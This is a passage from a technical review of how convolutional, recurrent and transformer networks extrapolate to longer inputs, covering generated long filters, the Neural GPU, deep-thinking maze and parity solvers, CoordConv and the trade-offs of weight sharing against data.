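Romero and colleagues tested a dilated network of fixed design, with filters of width 7 and seven levels, on the copying task. It solved the task at lengths of up to 1,000 and failed at 3,000 and 6,000. If each level has two convolutions, as in the design of Bai and colleagues, the receptive field is 1 + 2 × 6 × 127 = 1,525, which lies between the longest length it solved and the shortest length at which it failed.

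### Filters as long as the input

A filter as long as the input would remove the limit, but with a separate weight for each offset (the distance between an input and the output it affects) it needs a huge number of weights. Romero and colleagues compute the weights instead. A small neural network ψ takes an offset and returns the filter's weight there, so the layer computes

y(t) = ψ(0)·x(t) + ψ(1)·x(t−1) + … + ψ(t)·x(0).

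The number of parameters now depends only on ψ, not on the length of the filter. For sound recordings of 16,000 samples, their network had about 100,000 parameters, while an equivalent one with ordinary full-length filters would need 46.68 million. Convolving an input of length n with a filter of the same length takes on the order of n² multiplications if done directly, and on the order of n log n with the fast Fourier transform.

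The small network must be able to produce jagged filters. Networks with ReLU and similar activation functions could not, so Romero and colleagues used sine functions. Their results depend heavily on the base frequency of the sines. When they varied this frequency, accuracy on images of digits fed in as scrambled sequences of pixels ranged from 65.22% to 98.54%.

With this design, the same architecture solved the copying task at every length from 100 to 6,000. Knigge, Gu and colleagues (2023) used the same idea in *Modelling Long Range Dependencies in ND* to build a single architecture for sequences, images and 3D point clouds. They note that an ordinary network designed for images 32 pixels wide cannot connect the far sides of a 256-pixel image, and one designed for 256 pixels shrinks a 32-pixel image to nothing before the last layers. In both papers, the architecture stays the same across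 tasks, but new weights are trained for each task.

### Offsets larger than any in training

Weight sharing makes a filter's weight at offset 5 the same at every position, but it doesn't constrain how that weight relates to the one at offset 500. A network trained on inputs of length 64 never uses an offset above 63, so its training data doesn't determine what the filter should be further out. If the filter is a plain list of weights, those beyond offset 63 keep their starting values. If a function generates the filter, it will return a value for offset 500, but that value is a by-product of fitting the function at offsets 0 to 63.

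Suppose the filter should be 1 at every offset, so that the layer counts the ones seen so far. The function cos(0.003 × offset) fits well in training because it stays between 0.98 and 1 up to offset 63. At offset 511 it is 0.04, so the layer almost ignores the start of a 512-bit string. Even a perfect counting filter would not solve the parity task at every length. Later layers must turn the count into odd or even, and the output of a ReLU network is linear in the count beyond some point, so it cannot alternate indefinitely.

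An ordinary short filter is more predictable because its weights are exactly zero beyond its width, whatever the input length. This suits local tasks but not parity, which depends on every input bit.

Some designs restore part of this predictability. *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes HyenaND, an operator that multiplies each generated filter by a bell-shaped window of learned width. If that width is 20 positions, the window shrinks the weight at offset 100 to about four millionths of its value. This limits the harm distant weights can do on a longer input, but it also makes the filter nearly local again.

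The effect of a longer input also depends on whether it is sampled more densely or covers more time. HyenaND measures offsets as fractions of the grid, so a longer input stretches the filter. A weight at offset 32 on an input of length 64 moves to offset 256 on an input of length 512. This is correct if the same recording is sampled eight times as densely, because the two offsets cover the same stretch of time, but if the recording is eight times as long, the weight is applied at the wrong time offset. The HyenaND paper proves a limit on how much the output can change with length, and this limit grows in proportion to the departure from the training length.

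Tests at new sampling rates are therefore weak evidence about longer inputs, because they use no offsets outside the training range. Even so, the results vary by dataset. When Romero and colleagues tested at half the training sampling rate, accuracy fell only from 99.53% to 99.30% on pen movements, but from 71.66% to 65.96% on raw speech. At an eighth of the training rate, accuracy on speech fell to 40.33%.

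HyenaND reached long inputs by training on them. It extended the context of a DNA model, which combines long convolutions with a few attention layers, in stages from 8,000 to 16 million tokens, with further training along the way. At 16 million tokens, the extra training lowered the validation loss from 1.075 to 1.058. The loss per token also kept falling deeper into the sequence, so the model was using distant context. This is good evidence that such models can learn very long dependencies, but not that they can extrapolate to dependencies longer than those seen in training.

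Recurrent networks have no fixed limit on their receptive field, but they can also fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025), language models trained on contexts that were too short got rapidly worse at predicting text beyond the training length, and larger models needed longer training contexts to avoid this. More training could also make the problem worse. An 85-million-parameter model trained on 1,024-token contexts began to fail on longer text only after about 13 billion tokens of training.

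## Repeating one convolutional block to solve longer problems

A convolutional network with a fixed number of layers has a fixed receptive field. If all the layers use the same weights, the network can apply more of them to a longer input without further training, so its receptive field can grow with the problem. Such a network shares weights across depth as well as position.

Running parity is a simple example. Each position i holds its input bit x(i) and a provisional answer a(i), which starts at 0. At every step, all positions apply the same rule at once:

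a(i) ← |a(i−1) − x(i)|,

where the answer before the first position counts as 0. The result is 1 if exactly one of the two numbers is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the answers develop as follows:

| Step | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 1 |

After t steps, the first t answers are sure to be right. Once all the answers are right, further steps change nothing. A string of 512 bits takes at most 512 steps of the same rule. A network with separate weights in each of 32 layers could learn this computation for 32 bits, but it would have no trained layer for a 33rd step.

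Training may not find such a rule. Many other blocks also give the right answers on short strings after the number of steps used in training, and some of them fail when repeated more times.

### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, built a repeated convolutional network for arithmetic. Its state s is a grid as long as the input and four cells wide, with 24 numbers in each cell. The input symbols fill the first column, and everything else starts at zero. One layer replaces s with

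u·s + (1−u)·tanh(U∗(r·s) + B),

where ∗ is convolution with 3 by 3 filters, the dots multiply number by number, and tanh squashes its input into the range from −1 to 1. The gates u and r are also convolutions of s, squashed into the range from 0 to 1. Where u is 1, a cell keeps its old contents, and where u is 0, it takes new values computed from its neighbourhood. The gate r sets how much of the old state goes into those new values.

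One step consists of two such layers, and an input of n symbols gets n steps. The filters have about 31,000 weights for any n (two layers, each with three sets of 3 × 3 × 24 × 24). The number of steps and the work per step both grow in proportion to n, so the total work grows with n². A network with a fixed number of layers does work proportional to n, which is too little for any multiplication method Kaiser and Sutskever knew of. Theorists had already shown that n² is enough for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule, because it can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

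The network trained on pairs of numbers of up to 20 bits each, written one after the other, so a 20-bit problem has 41 symbols and a 2,000-bit problem has 4,001. An answer counted as correct only if every bit was right.

| Bits per number | Neural GPU, addition | Recurrent network with a stack, addition | Recurrent network with attention, addition | Neural GPU, multiplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
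| 20 (as in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These scores come from searches over 729 training runs with different settings and random starts. Many of the trained networks worked at 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked without error at 2,000.

Sharing one set of weights across all steps also made the network hard to train. Kaiser and Sutskever therefore started with six sets and rotated through them from step to step. They added a penalty that gradually pulled the sets together, then averaged them into one. Without this, the network had trouble fitting even its training data on multiplication.

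*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) later tested the effect on 13 tasks with 15 random starts each. In networks with 128 channels, sharing one set of weights from the beginning of training cut the percentage of runs that fitted the training data from 99% to 77%, but raised the percentage that reached 99% accuracy on longer inputs from 53% to 62%. This increase is small for the number of runs, so it is only weak evidence that strict sharing helps networks generalise to longer inputs.

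### Carries that random numbers almost never contain

Random sums are an easy test of addition because they seldom need a long carry. A carry passes through a place only if exactly one of the two bits there is 1, which happens half the time, so it travels at least k places with probability 2^−k. Only about one random 2,000-bit sum in 2,100 contains a carry that passes through 20 places or more, so a perfect score on random sums is almost no evidence that a model handles such carries.

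Price and colleagues tested sums with long carries. Their networks got more than 99% of random sums completely correct, even when the sums were far longer than those seen in training, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. In decimal addition, a carry passes through a place only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits. Most networks became unreliable on decimal sums when a carry had to travel more than 6 digits.

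Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that. The resulting networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not of length 30.

A few random starts did much better than the rest. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 random starts and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the starts. Another 5.5% reached at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that carries across 1,000 digits would take about 200 million random starts.

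The networks had similar gaps in multiplication. One with under 1% error on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2 but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded with zeros in the same way.

A carry can travel 20 places and then stop, even though every step uses the same weights. One possible reason is that the state consists of continuous numbers, which can drift. If a carry signal starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 0.97, it is 0.54 after 20 steps and 0.40 after 30. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network would be right at 20 steps and wrong at 30. The decay would not show up in the training error if the training problems needed at most 20 steps.

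The work of Freivalds and Liepins (2017) in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* fits this explanation. They used a single set of weights throughout and replaced the smooth squashing functions with ones that reach their limits, so a value can stay at exactly 1. They also added gates that copy a value to the next cell, which makes it easier to move information sideways.

On multiplication, all five of their networks got nearly every bit right at ten times the training length. With the smooth functions, the networks fitted the training data easily but did poorly on longer numbers. At about 100 times the training length, the best of the five new networks got at least one bit wrong in 19 of 1,024 answers, and most made a few mistakes even on short numbers. Freivalds and Liepins tested random numbers, so their results do not show how the networks handle long carries.

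### Deep-thinking networks

The Neural GPU ties the number of steps to the input length. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks on small problems with a fixed number of steps, then used more steps at test time. The repeated block has four convolutional layers with filters of width 3. For comparison, they trained feed-forward networks with the same layers but separate weights in every block.

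The repeated-block and feed-forward networks both trained on 32-bit strings to compute running parity, which the paper calls prefix sums. A test string counted as solved only if the whole output was correct. With nine to eleven steps, the repeated block solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings, only slightly more than the 22% to 25% that feed-forward networks of equal depth solved. Running the repeated block for more steps raised its accuracy above 90%.

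A wider receptive field cannot explain this, since a 68-layer feed-forward network has the same receptive field as the repeated block after 16 steps but did far worse. Feed-forward networks of up to 528 layers never got above 53%. The repeated block's outputs settled from left to right, as in the hand-written rule for parity.

These networks also extrapolated from 9 by 9 mazes to 13 by 13, but not much further. When they ran for too many steps, their accuracy collapsed, a problem later called overthinking. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced two changes to prevent it.

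The first change feeds the input x back into the block at every step. If r is the block and φ the state, the update is

φ(k) = r(φ(k−1), x)

instead of φ(k) = r(φ(k−1)). In the old version, anything about the problem that the state loses is gone for good.

The second change keeps the block from relying on the step count. During training, the procedure runs the block for a random number of steps without updating any weights. It then continues from the resulting state for another random number of steps and trains the block to give the right answer at the end of this second run. The two runs together never exceed 30 steps. Because the second run can start at different points in the computation, the block can't learn behaviour that works only at a particular step, such as the fifth.

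Each row of the table averages several networks, which trained on 32-bit strings or 9 by 9 mazes:

| Network | 512-bit strings solved | 59 by 59 mazes solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward, separate weights in every block | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated block | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated block, step count hidden | 11.3% | 0% |
| Repeated block, input fed back | 96.2% | 82.7% |
| Repeated block, both changes | 97.1% | 97.3% |

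The averages leave out runs that fitted less than 99% of the training data, including one in five of the maze networks that had the input fed back.

The receptive field sets a minimum number of steps. With the input fed back, each step adds five layers, and there are four more layers outside the repeated block. If all filters have width 3, the 30 steps used in training reach 154 places to the left, and the last bit of a 512-bit string needs 102 steps to depend on the first. The accuracy of the networks with both changes peaked at 237 steps on average, more than twice that minimum. Without the hidden step count, it peaked at 466.

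The best networks, run for 2,000 steps, solved 74 of 100 test mazes of size 201 by 201. Twenty of the 26 failures had one wrong pixel out of 166,464. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved maze of 801 by 801, which took 20,000 steps, equivalent to about 100,000 layers.

They also replaced the networks' state after 50 steps on one maze with the state from a different maze. Networks with the input fed back still solved the first maze at least 97% of the time, while the others never did. When they flipped one bit of a 48-bit string that a network had already solved, the answers took longer to recover the closer the bit was to the start. Flipping an earlier bit changes more of the later answers, so the correction has further to travel.

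Even with these changes, training can be unstable. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) attributes this to the size of the state, which the design does not control. If each step enlarges the state by 10%, it grows 17-fold over 30 steps and about 10^41-fold over 1,000. To fix this, the paper proposes a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much one step can enlarge the difference between two states.

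*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) distinguishes harder problems of a fixed size, which only need more rounds, from larger inputs, which also require the block to work the same way at every size. Chess puzzles belong to the first group because the board is always 8 by 8. On puzzles rated harder than those in training, Bansal and colleagues' networks that fed the input back and hid the step count solved 82.7%, compared with 78.8% for the plain repeated block and 61.2% for the feed-forward network. These two changes helped much less here than on long strings and large mazes.

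### What the maze networks learned

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested Bansal and colleagues' maze network on mazes that differed from the training data in ways other than size. All the training mazes had exactly one route between any two points, and the start was always a dead end, with only one open neighbour.

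They first confirmed the result on larger mazes. With 3,000 steps, the network solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99 by 99. When they then let the start be anywhere, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72. Running more steps did not help, and accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours.

The patch argument probably explains these failures, because a start with two open neighbours produces a patch that never occurred in training. A larger maze still has only one start, which would explain why the failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew.

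Knutson and colleagues also removed some walls at random, which creates loops and therefore several possible routes. Accuracy dropped quickly as the share of removed walls rose, and the wrong answers still contained the loops. This is how a known method called dead-end filling fails:

- Block every open cell that has only one open neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal.
- Repeat until nothing changes.

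In a maze without loops, the cells that remain open are exactly the route from start to goal. In a loop, every cell has at least two open neighbours, so the method never blocks any of them. The rule depends only on a cell's immediate neighbours and is the same everywhere, so a repeated convolutional block can apply it. The number of steps depends on the length of the longest dead-end branch.

On 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. In these mazes the start was a dead end. When it isn't, dead-end filling still works but the network often fails, so the network has not learned exactly this method either.

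The network has learned an algorithm in the sense that its procedure keeps working on mazes with over 100 times the area of those in training, which takes far more than memorising examples. But the procedure is not a general method for finding the shortest path. On every training maze, finding the shortest path and filling dead ends give the same answer, so training could not favour one over the other. The Neural GPU's carries are a similar case, because a rule that carries forever and one that fades after 20 places give the same results on 20-digit numbers. In both cases, success on larger inputs of the same kind did not predict success on inputs that were unusual in some other way.

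Knutson and colleagues retrained networks on more varied 9 by 9 mazes, in which each wall had a 1% chance of being removed. Overall accuracy on the test mazes rose sharply, but the retrained networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer matched any method the researchers could identify.

They also found that the original network rarely settles into a fixed state, although Bansal and colleagues had supposed that it does. On 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 by 59, it ended up alternating between two states. The answers were still right because both states gave the same output. A rule that halts the network once its state stops changing would never trigger on such a maze.

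### Maze solvers since 2025

Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, pushed sharing and locality further. Their network has a single small rule that updates a cell from its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and at each step only a random selection of the cells update. Training continues from states that the network reached earlier, much like Bansal and colleagues' hidden step count, and adds noise and damage to them. After training on 9 by 9 mazes, it solved every maze in the same tests:

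| Maze size | Deep-thinking network (784,000 weights) | Cellular automaton (10,000 weights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 by 13 | 99.9%, 100 steps | 100%, 300 steps |
| 59 by 59 | 97.3%, 1,000 steps | 100%, 2,000 steps |
| 201 by 201 | 74.0%, 2,000 steps | 100%, 13,000 steps |

The automaton's result is the strongest length extrapolation on mazes so far, with about one eightieth of the deep-thinking network's weights. The deep-thinking network ran for far fewer steps at the largest size, which may explain some of the gap. The automaton's design also stops information from passing through walls, which the deep-thinking network had to learn. The benchmark contains only mazes without loops, so the perfect scores don't show whether the automaton would avoid the failures that Knutson and colleagues found.

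Another set of tests used mazes with several solutions, but the training and test mazes were both 30 by 30. The automaton got 87% or 95% right, depending on which method produced the reference paths.

*2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained a cellular automaton on 30 by 30 mazes and tested it on 1,000 mazes from a different generator, with other wall densities and corridor shapes. The automaton found a valid path in all of them and the shortest path in 99.4%. This suggests that repeated local rules can cope with some changes in the kind of maze, though the test mazes were the same size as the training mazes.

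*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) changed only the size of the mazes between training and testing. Its network has 32,000 weights and passes information between neighbouring points of a graph, so it is local and shares weights, but it is not a convolution on a grid. After training on 30 by 30 mazes, it solved 81% of mazes at 90 by 90 and 47% at 120 by 120, with 2,048 steps in each case. Using a learned part of the network to decide when to stop gave much worse results than running for the full number of steps. Without a reliable stopping signal, a user has to choose a number of steps large enough for the biggest input.

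### Repetition without convolution

All the networks above combine repetition with local connections, so their results do not show which of the two matters more. Feed-forward convolutional networks solved none of the 512-bit strings, which suggests that convolution without repetition is not enough. Repeated transformers have repetition without local connections, because attention connects each position to every earlier one or to all the others.

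*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which five people each hold a ball of a different colour and swap balls in pairs. The network reads the starting colours and the list of swaps, and must report who holds which ball at the end. Training used 2 to 10 swaps. One transformer applied a single block once per swap. Another had seven separate blocks and used about the same amount of computation on the training lengths. Both solved every test case of the trained length.

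| Number of swaps | One block, repeated | Seven separate blocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 10 (as in training) | 100% | 100% |
| 11 to 19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| 20 to 40 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 40 to 80 | about 0% | about 0% |

Repetition therefore helps even without convolution, but in these experiments only up to about twice the training length. A larger repeated operator reached 35.1% at 20 to 40 swaps, while a larger fixed network stayed at zero. Running another repeated model for 25% more steps than the number of swaps raised its score from 20.0% to 29.4%, but running it for many more steps gave smaller gains. None of these changes gave useful accuracy beyond 40 swaps.

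The gain also depends on how the network receives position information. When Jung and colleagues added a standard code for each item's absolute position, which convolutional filters don't need, the repeated block's score at 11 to 19 swaps dropped from 90.6% to 18.0%. Later swaps then had codes that no swap had in training, much like the learned position embeddings in the convolutional model that failed on SCAN.

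The ball task has no convolutional version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, come closer to a direct comparison because they also tested repeated transformers on the parity benchmark that Bansal and colleagues used. The transformers that learned tasks of this type mostly worked from left to right and solved a roughly constant number of positions per repetition, although attention could in principle combine distant positions at once.

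The number of positions a network solved per repetition depended on its training schedule. In one family of tasks, networks trained with as many repetitions as positions solved one position per repetition, and those trained with a quarter as many repetitions solved four. Extra repetitions at test time let slow networks finish the later positions, but too many could make correct answers wrong again. One group of networks had 97% accuracy on 32 positions after 16 repetitions and 78% after 48.

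On the parity benchmark, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that repeated transformers extrapolated to strings four times as long as those in training, counting only fully correct outputs. The deep-thinking networks solved 97% of strings 16 times as long as their training strings. Locality may explain part of the gap, because attention has to select the relevant positions from a list that grows with the string. But the networks also differ in size and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of locality. The transformer result still shows that repetition can take a network well past its training length on this task without convolution.

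## When shared weights are the wrong assumption, and when data can replace them

Sharing weights helps when the right response to a pattern is the same at every position in the input. Some tasks don't meet this condition because the answer is a position. Others meet it only roughly, and a network with enough training data may do better on them by learning a separate response at each position.

### Turning coordinates into pixels

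In *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) gave networks a simple task, which was to take two numbers, x and y, and light up the pixel at that position on a 64 by 64 canvas. They split the 3,136 possible positions into training and test sets in two ways. The uniform split set aside a random fifth for testing, so nearly every test pixel had training pixels beside it. The quadrant split used three quarters of the area for training and the remaining quarter for testing.

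Their convolutional networks had six layers, each doubling the width of the feature map. On the uniform split, the best one had about 200,000 weights and reached 86% accuracy after more than an hour of training. On the quadrant split, accuracy was close to zero, even for networks that had memorised the training positions.

Equivariance does not help here because the network receives the target's position as two numbers, x and y. Moving the target one pixel to the right changes x slightly but does not shift the input, so the guarantee about shifted inputs does not apply.

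Liu and colleagues' remedy, CoordConv, adds channels to a convolutional layer's input that hold each position's own coordinates, i and j, scaled to run from −1 to 1. For this task, the network also copies x and y to every position. A filter of width 1 then receives four numbers and can compute a score such as

−(x − i)² − (y − j)²,

which is highest at the requested pixel. The formula is the same at every pixel, so weight sharing suits the task again. CoordConv networks with about 7,500 weights got every position right on both splits after 10 to 20 seconds of training. If training sets the weights on the coordinate channels to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution.

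The quadrant split tests only a mild form of position extrapolation, because the three training quadrants contain every value of x and every value of y, and only the combinations are new. On a wider canvas, either the coordinates would run past 1 or the steps between neighbouring pixels would shrink, and neither occurs in training. Liu and colleagues note that the layer can run outside its original area if the coordinates extend with it, but its outputs there may be wrong.

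They also reversed the task, asking the network to report the coordinates of a single white pixel. An exactly translation-invariant network must give the same answer for every such image. A convolutional network with dense final layers was accurate to within half a pixel on the uniform split and, as expected with dense layers, failed completely on the quadrant split. A network with global pooling was off by about five pixels on the held-out quadrant, so it must have had some position information, probably from the image borders. A CoordConv network with 900 weights did well on both splits.

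CoordConv helps less when the answer does not depend on position. Adding it to ResNet-50 raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, which is within the noise. When a network had to draw boxes around digits scattered on a canvas, CoordConv improved the overlap between its boxes and the true ones by 24%. For agents learning nine Atari games, CoordConv helped in six, made little difference in two and slightly hurt performance in one.

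### Lower variance against a fixed error

Most tasks fall between these extremes, and the right answer depends slightly on position. Suppose a model must estimate one number for each of ten positions from n measurements, spread evenly across the positions, with a noise variance of 1. The true numbers vary between positions with a variance of 0.01. Separate estimates use n/10 measurements each, so their average squared error is 10/n. A single shared estimate uses all n measurements but can't capture the differences between positions, so its average squared error is 1/n + 0.01.

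| Measurements | Error, separate estimates | Error, shared estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 900 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0101 |

Sharing reduces the variance tenfold but adds a fixed error that more data can't remove. The shared estimate is more accurate up to 900 measurements, after which separate estimates are better. But a position with no measurements would have no separate estimate, however much data the other nine had, while the shared estimate would typically be off by about 0.1 there.

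Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, prove a general version of this trade-off. They take a set of transformations, such as all shifts of a grid, and measure how much each can change a model's loss when applied to both the input and the correct answer. λ is the share of transformations that change the loss by at most ε. An exactly equivariant model has ε = 0 and λ = 1.

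The fixed error comes from inputs that the model must treat alike even though their correct answers differ. In the earlier odd-or-even example, the correct answers for 00010 and 00001 are 0 and 1. The best single answer for both is ½, which gives a squared error of ¼ no matter how many examples the model trains on. If the model may deviate from exact symmetry by ε = 0.1, the error falls to 0.4² = 0.16.

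For a finite set of transformations and enough data, their bound on the total error is, up to constant factors and a term that does not depend on the symmetry,

2ε + max(Cλ^(1/d) − ε, 0)² + C₁/√(nλ).

Here n is the number of examples, d is the dimension of the set of transformations (1 for shifts along a line), and C grows with how quickly the correct answer changes from one input to the next. As λ grows, the fixed error (the middle term) grows and the variance (the last term) shrinks. More data favours less symmetry. With ε = 0, d = 1 and both constants equal to 1, the bound is lowest at λ = 0.23 for 100 examples and at λ = 0.09 for 10,000.

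The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but not how much symmetry to build in. Its middle term grows with λ even for an exactly symmetric task, because C measures only how smooth the correct answer is. Petrache and Trivedi do not expect such a general bound to be sharp. *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) offers some experimental support for a partial inductive bias. It describes fully connected networks whose bias can be adjusted continuously, and suggests that an intermediate amount may be best at moderate amounts of computation.

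### Fully connected networks that learn to be local

A network doesn't need built-in locality and weight sharing if it can learn them. The table gives accuracies from Neyshabur (2020), *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, for networks whose first layer was convolutional, locally connected or fully connected, followed by two dense layers. Each network was trained for 4,000 passes through the data. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

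| First layer | Weights in the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 138 million | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Locally connected | 147 million | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Fully connected | 256 million | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |
| Fully connected, trained to be sparse | 256 million at the start | 85.2% | 59.6% | 94.1% |

On CIFAR-10, locality improved accuracy by about seven percentage points and weight sharing by about one. The small gain from sharing fits Mori and Weber's result that correlations between positions reduce its advantage. The dense layers above may also have limited this gain, since they have separate weights for each position.

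The last row uses Neyshabur's β-LASSO training method. After each gradient step, it pulls every weight towards zero by a small fixed amount and then sets all weights below a cut-off to zero. The method does not use information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change its results. Even so, the surviving first-layer weights formed local filters, and there were fewer of these weights than in the locally connected network.

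The method does not learn weight sharing, and Neyshabur explains why. His generalisation bound depends on how much information is needed to describe the network. Describing a zero weight takes almost none, but listing which weights are equal can take as much as describing the weights themselves, unless the pattern is simple. Pulling weights towards each other without such a pattern should therefore not help.

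These accuracies are all for positions seen in training. Like weight decay, β-LASSO would shrink the weights attached to pixels that are always blank in training to zero, so anything that later appeared there would not affect the network's output.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) observed something closer to weight sharing in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*. They trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer to distinguish two kinds of random image, one with a coarser texture than the other. The images had wrap-around edges and the same statistics at every position. A network with 100 hidden units, trained on 28 by 28 images with a new image at every step, was more than 98% accurate.

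About half of the hidden units developed local filters, with large weights in one small region, and the other half developed wave patterns across the whole picture. Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local each unit was by dividing the sum of the fourth powers of its weights by the square of the sum of its squared weights. This ratio is 1/25 for a unit with 25 equal weights and the rest zero, and 1/784 for a unit that weights all 784 pixels equally. In one-dimensional tests, the local filters had similar shapes, together covered the whole input, and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

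The local filters formed only when the images had sharp edges. When the researchers replaced these images with Gaussian ones that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels, all the units learned waves and none became local, though accuracy was only slightly lower. Units learn waves from pairwise correlations that are the same everywhere in the image, and they need correlations among four pixels at a time to learn local filters.

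Learning the filters also took a lot of data. With a fixed training set, Ingrosso and Goldt used 100,000 examples per input pixel, or 40 million images of 20 by 20 pixels. CIFAR-10, by comparison, has 50,000 training images. Texture was equally common at every position in training, so the experiment shows that data can teach a network to repeat a filter across the positions the data cover. It did not test positions outside that range.

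d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, gave a fully connected network the bias at the start and then removed the constraint. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and at various moments copied it into a fully connected network that computed the same function. From then on, every weight could change separately.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
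| --- | --- |
| Fully connected, random start | 55% to 57.5% |
| Fully connected, started as an untrained convolutional network | about 62.5% |
| Convolutional throughout | about 72% |
| Fully connected, started as a convolutional network after about 20 passes | slightly above the convolutional network |

The freed networks stayed close to convolutions. The weights outside the original filter windows never made up more than 8% of the total size of the weights, compared with 97% in an ordinary fully connected network. These weights learned faint silhouettes of whole objects, which were useless alone but raised accuracy when combined with the filters. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the convolutional constraint matters most early in training, when it leads the network to a region of good solutions that a random start misses. This agrees with the theorems on sample complexity, whose proofs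 rely on random starting weights with no preferred direction.

They did not test new positions either. A freed network might do better there than one trained from a random start, because first-layer weights attached to pixels that stay blank would keep the filter values they had when the network was freed.

### Vision transformers and larger training sets

The best-known case against built-in bias comes from vision transformers. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared them with ResNets after pretraining on image collections of different sizes. The transformers overtook the ResNets as the pretraining set grew, as *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) recounts. *IBiT* (2025) reports that they need 14 million to 300 million images to do this. Hybrids that fed convolutional features into a transformer did better on smaller collections, but according to *Do Transformers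 Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) this advantage vanished on larger ones, and the plain transformer was still improving at 300 million images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training trumps inductive bias.

Later work weakened that conclusion. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) points out that ResNets trained with modern methods reach similar accuracy, so part of the transformers' lead came from training methods. It also describes how Touvron and colleagues trained transformers without the huge collections by having them imitate a convolutional network with 84 million weights, which gave the transformers some of that network's behaviour without its structure.

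In most recent results, the benefit of built-in bias depends on the amount of data. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs* (2025) concludes from the literature that convolutional networks do better when training starts from scratch or pretraining data are limited, and that transformers commonly do better otherwise. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives transformers a bias towards nearby patches. The gains were marginal for large models with ample data but substantial when fine-tuning data were scarce, even for models with hundreds of millions of weights.

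Fully connected networks are a better test than vision transformers of whether data can replace weight sharing, because vision transformers share weights themselves. They apply the same weights to every patch, and only the position embeddings distinguish one patch from another, though they do give up locality. Fully connected networks have neither weight sharing nor locality, and *Scaling MLPs* (2023) found that they also perform surprisingly well after enough pretraining. For a given amount of compute, they did best with smaller models and more training examples than other architectures, as one would expect if the examples have to supply the missing bias.

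### When built-in rotation helps

In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) measured when data can replace a built-in symmetry, in this case rotation. They modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to share each filter across four orientations, much as a convolution shares it across positions. Turning the image by 90 degrees then only rearranges the network's features. The modified network has about 8 million weights instead of 50 million.

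They trained both versions from scratch on nine image collections with 3,300 to 262,000 training images. The modified version was more accurate on all nine, by 10.3 percentage points on average. The advantage shrank by about 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images. Their fitted line gives an advantage of 13.9 points at 10,000 images, 4.1 at 100,000 and zero at about 267,000. When they first trained both versions on ImageNet, the ordinary version was more accurate on all nine collections, by 2.8 points on average.

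This is the pattern in the table of separate and shared estimates, but the break-even point is rough. It lies just beyond the largest collection, and the slope it depends on falls from 9.7 to 6.2 points without the aircraft photographs. A rotation-equivariant transformer trained from scratch had a similar average advantage, 10.5 points, but this advantage was less closely linked to the number of images.

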